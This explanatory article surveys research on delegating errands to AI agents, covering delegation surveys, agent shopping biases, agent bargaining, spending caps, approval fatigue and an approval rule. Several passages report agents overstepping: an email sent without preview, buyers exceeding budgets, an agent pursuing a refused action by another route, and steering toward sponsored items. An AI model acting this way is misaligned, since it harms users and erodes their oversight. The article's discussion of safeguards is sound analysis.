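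An agent can clear up a vague instruction by asking questions, but its questions can also steer the user. If it asks which airline's miles a traveler collects before asking when she wants to arrive, it may settle on an airline too early. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this kind of influence with simulated shoppers and cites experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 real people. In those experiments, a chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored e-books got substantially more people to pick them than ordinary placement in search results did. The persuaded people were not significantly more likely to trade their book for a dollar, so the experiments don't show that they regretted the choice.

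### What people say they would delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages. Professional matters (1.96) and physical health (1.95) were lower, and emotional support (1.51) was lowest. Apart from emotional support, all the averages were within half a point of each other, close to "a moderate amount". Individual answers varied more: about 25 percent wanted to hand over a communication task entirely, and 32 percent wanted no AI at all for emotional support.

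People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 0.47 points more automation, after the researchers controlled for the other answers. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with 0.08 points less, so someone who was extremely worried scored only about 0.3 points below someone who wasn't worried at all. Worries about privacy made no measurable difference.

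Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, only 8.8 percent of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a veto. Participants were asked how the AI should do the task, so those who took a final check for granted may not have mentioned it.

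The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI. About 62 percent had a positive attitude to it, and more than half used chatbots at least once a day. They judged imaginary agents that were assumed to be able to do the whole task. A survey like this can't show what people would do after an agent booked the wrong day, or whether someone who asks for a final check would still read the agent's approval requests in the tenth week.

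### An email that went out without a preview

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, send email and run commands on the user's computer. After each task they rated it on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
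| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email was the task that upset people. All 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw had sent it without showing it to them first. The researchers had rated the submission check as more serious, but students could still look at the file before handing it in, and hardly anyone asked for more control. In the planning task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a new file in their folder, although the plan was useful.

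Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*. They argue that it comes from the agent exceeding its permission, not from errors in its work. The students' comments support this, since several praised the email but still objected to its being sent. But the email also had the lowest success rating, so disappointment with the result may have contributed. It is also unclear whether the agent exceeded its permission, because the task was to write *and* send an email. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought it should have stopped first. These students seem to have realized only afterwards that they had not meant to delegate the sending.

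The study was small and tested only one agent, which happened not to show previews. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and the email went to a test account.

### How agents shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked AI models to pick a good product for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025.

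The researchers then fitted a formula that gives each product points for its features. A feature worth *b* points multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by e^*b*. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop was worth 1.06 points, which multiplies the odds by e^1.06, or 2.89. A product that the model chose 10 percent of the time has odds of 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. The badge raises these to 0.321, a probability of 24 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same badge raised the probability from 10 to 43 percent. A "Sponsored" badge lowered it to between 8 and 9 percent.

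Position also had a large effect. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 points, and price subtracted 1.623 times its logarithm. The top row could therefore make up for a price about 2.1 times as high (e^(1.224/1.623)). The figure was similar for GPT-4.1, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash the top row could make up for a price only 17 percent higher. The doubling is a rough estimate because it extrapolates from modest price changes.

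The user's instructions matter. The newest models almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand. Telling them to ignore position barely helped, but adding that price mattered most made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge. The woman flying to Lisbon would do better to ask for a flight after nine, with a suitcase, for less than €150 in total than to ask for a cheap flight and warn the agent against advertising.

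Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the agents. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was shopping. The change made no measurable difference in three-quarters of cases, but in a few the effect was very large. For example, GPT-4.1 chose one mouse pad 21.8 percentage points more often after the rewrite.

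Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers on the same pages, and people also favour top results and recommended products, so the agents may be no worse than the people they replace. However, everyone who uses the same model shares its biases, which can change suddenly. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. Newer models may behave differently.

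### When two agents bargain

In some markets the other side will have an agent too. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI models haggle over real products such as cars, electronics and homes. The buyer's agent knew its budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. Stronger models got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers. The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Switching buyer models changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the seller was GPT-3.5, a weak model, while switching seller models changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

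Some buyer agents spent more than their budget or paid more than the retail price. Agents with large budgets also got smaller discounts than agents with small ones, although all had instructions to get the lowest possible price. A spending limit written into the instructions may therefore not stop the agent from overspending, and may even make it bargain less hard. A limit set on the payment card avoids both problems because it works even if the agent doesn't know about it.

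*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial of this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic each told an AI model in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The company then gave each of them an agent with $100 to spend. The agents traded for a week without asking anyone to approve a deal. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

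The company also ran three more versions of the market that didn't count. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. The stronger model sold one broken folding bike for $65, while the smaller model sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

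The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06, where 4 was exactly fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 ranked the stronger model's results higher and 11 ranked them lower. If people had chosen at random, a split at least this favourable to the stronger model would occur about one time in six. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices.

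The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and they traded cheap things with colleagues, so the market was much friendlier than most. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. They had spoken for less than ten minutes, and the agent could not go back to him with more questions.

A stronger model can be a worse bargainer for the person it represents. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 split the gains more evenly with the seller than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini did. When there was more money to divide, GPT-4o-mini earned its buyer a significantly higher profit. A buyer who pays extra for a stronger model may therefore get one that leaves more of the gains to the seller.

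### Five ways to limit an agent

The woman has several ways to limit what the agent does with her money and her name, but mistakes can get past each of them.

| Control | What it does for the flight | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The card refuses any payment above €250 | A €130 ticket for the wrong day |
| List of permitted actions | The agent may search and book, but not send email | A harmful combination of permitted actions |
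| Approval | The agent stops before it pays | A mistake that she overlooks in the request |
| Log | She can see which sites the agent searched | Everything that happens before she reads it |
| Undo | She cancels a refundable ticket | A non-refundable ticket, an email already sent |

Suppose she lets the agent read her email and fill in web forms. Both are harmless until the agent copies her passport number from an email into a form on a fake airline site. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

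Refusing an agent's request may not stop it from looking for another way to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who refused several requests and then saw the agent carry on by a different route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. Sometimes the user wants the agent to find another route, for example one that avoids a private file. But someone who says no to one payment page may not want to buy at all.

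Whether a purchase can be undone depends largely on the seller. In the United States, when a customer books directly with an airline at least a week before departure, the airline must either hold the fare for 24 hours or allow free cancellation during that time. Under this rule, an agent that books the wrong day on Monday evening does little harm if the woman reads the confirmation on Tuesday morning.

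If she misses the deadline, it is unclear who pays. She could demand her money back from a travel agency that had booked the wrong day, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that a language model's answers come with no professional responsibility or liability. The airline will probably treat her as the buyer, even if the AI agent made the booking.

### The cost of approving everything

The most cautious setting makes the agent ask before every step. If it asks 40 times a day and she spends 15 seconds on each request, that takes 10 minutes a day, or about 61 hours a year. Many requests will be for trivial steps such as opening a web page, so she will soon be tempted to stop reading them. Engineers call this *approval fatigue*.

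Most of the data on handing whole tasks to AI agents come from programmers, who were among the first to use agents all day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of requests to carry out a single step. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly attentive person would approve 99 percent of requests if 99 percent were harmless.

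In a controlled test described in the same article, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a second AI system reviews each command, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

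If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who gets 40 requests a day would see about 15 dangerous ones a year. Someone who catches 13.6 percent of them would spend 61 hours clicking and still let about 13 through, while a check that blocks 89 percent would let through one or two.

Anthropic sells the automatic check and had just made it the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. Even so, the difference is very large. In October 2026 the company announced that it would also make the check the default in most of its other apps, although the published data come only from programming. A command that deletes a database may be easier to spot than a flight booked for the wrong day, which looks like any other booking.

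Many users switch off approval requests before fatigue sets in. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had shown a command but not what it would do to the files; some reports involved both. A request to approve "submit form 3" is just as useless to everyday users, because it doesn't show what submitting the form will do.

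*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between repeated requests and an automatic reviewer over which they have little or no control. Programmers can also confine an agent to a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer where mistakes do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut requests by 84 percent, which would leave about six of the 40. But an agent can't buy a flight inside a sandbox, because it has to reach the airline.

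Experienced programmers seem to find a middle way between approving every step and giving up control. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. That works for a long job they can follow on a screen, but not for a payment, which takes a second and leaves no time to interrupt.

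### When an agent should have to ask

A simple rule would let the agent work on its own unless a step is irreversible, costly or personal. A step is costly if it exceeds an amount the user has set, and personal if it reveals private information or contacts someone in her name. On the Lisbon errand, the agent could search, compare and put a refundable hold on a seat without asking, but it would have to ask before paying for the ticket or emailing the cousin. If the rule cuts 40 requests a day to four, she can spend a minute on each and still save six minutes.

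The evidence fits this rule fairly well. The students objected most to an agent taking a step that they couldn't undo and that another person would see. Anthropic's users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of single steps. This suggests that users read requests that are rare and concern the whole task, though some may have wanted a different plan. The request should also state the result in words the user can check, such as "€130, non-refundable, 7 June, leaving 10.30, one suitcase".

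One weakness of the rule is that somebody has to classify each step. If the agent does it, the same misunderstanding can lead it to choose the wrong step and then mislabel it. Some steps are hard for anyone to classify. A user can cancel a subscription later, but she may forget to, and she can delete a message from a group chat, but everyone may have read it by then.

If the agent has to ask only about payments over €10, it could sign her up for 20 subscriptions at €8 each, a total of €160 a month, without asking once. She therefore needs a limit on the monthly total as well as on each payment. A limit that suits an ordinary week may be too low in the week of the wedding, when she would be happy for the agent to spend €60 on flowers without asking.

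The rule covers the last step but not the shortlist. She can approve a correct, clearly described €130 ticket without knowing that the agent overlooked one for €95. To catch that, she would have to search for herself now and then and compare the results.

Waiting for approval can also cost money. If the fare rises overnight while the request sits unread on her phone, she might wish the agent had booked without asking.

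The rule's most serious weakness is that it depends on people paying attention. Anthropic's testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before many requests had tired them. Asking less often may therefore help less than expected, especially if the agent's last ten requests were all fine. A spending cap on the card and a ticket she can cancel still protect her if she approves a request without reading it.
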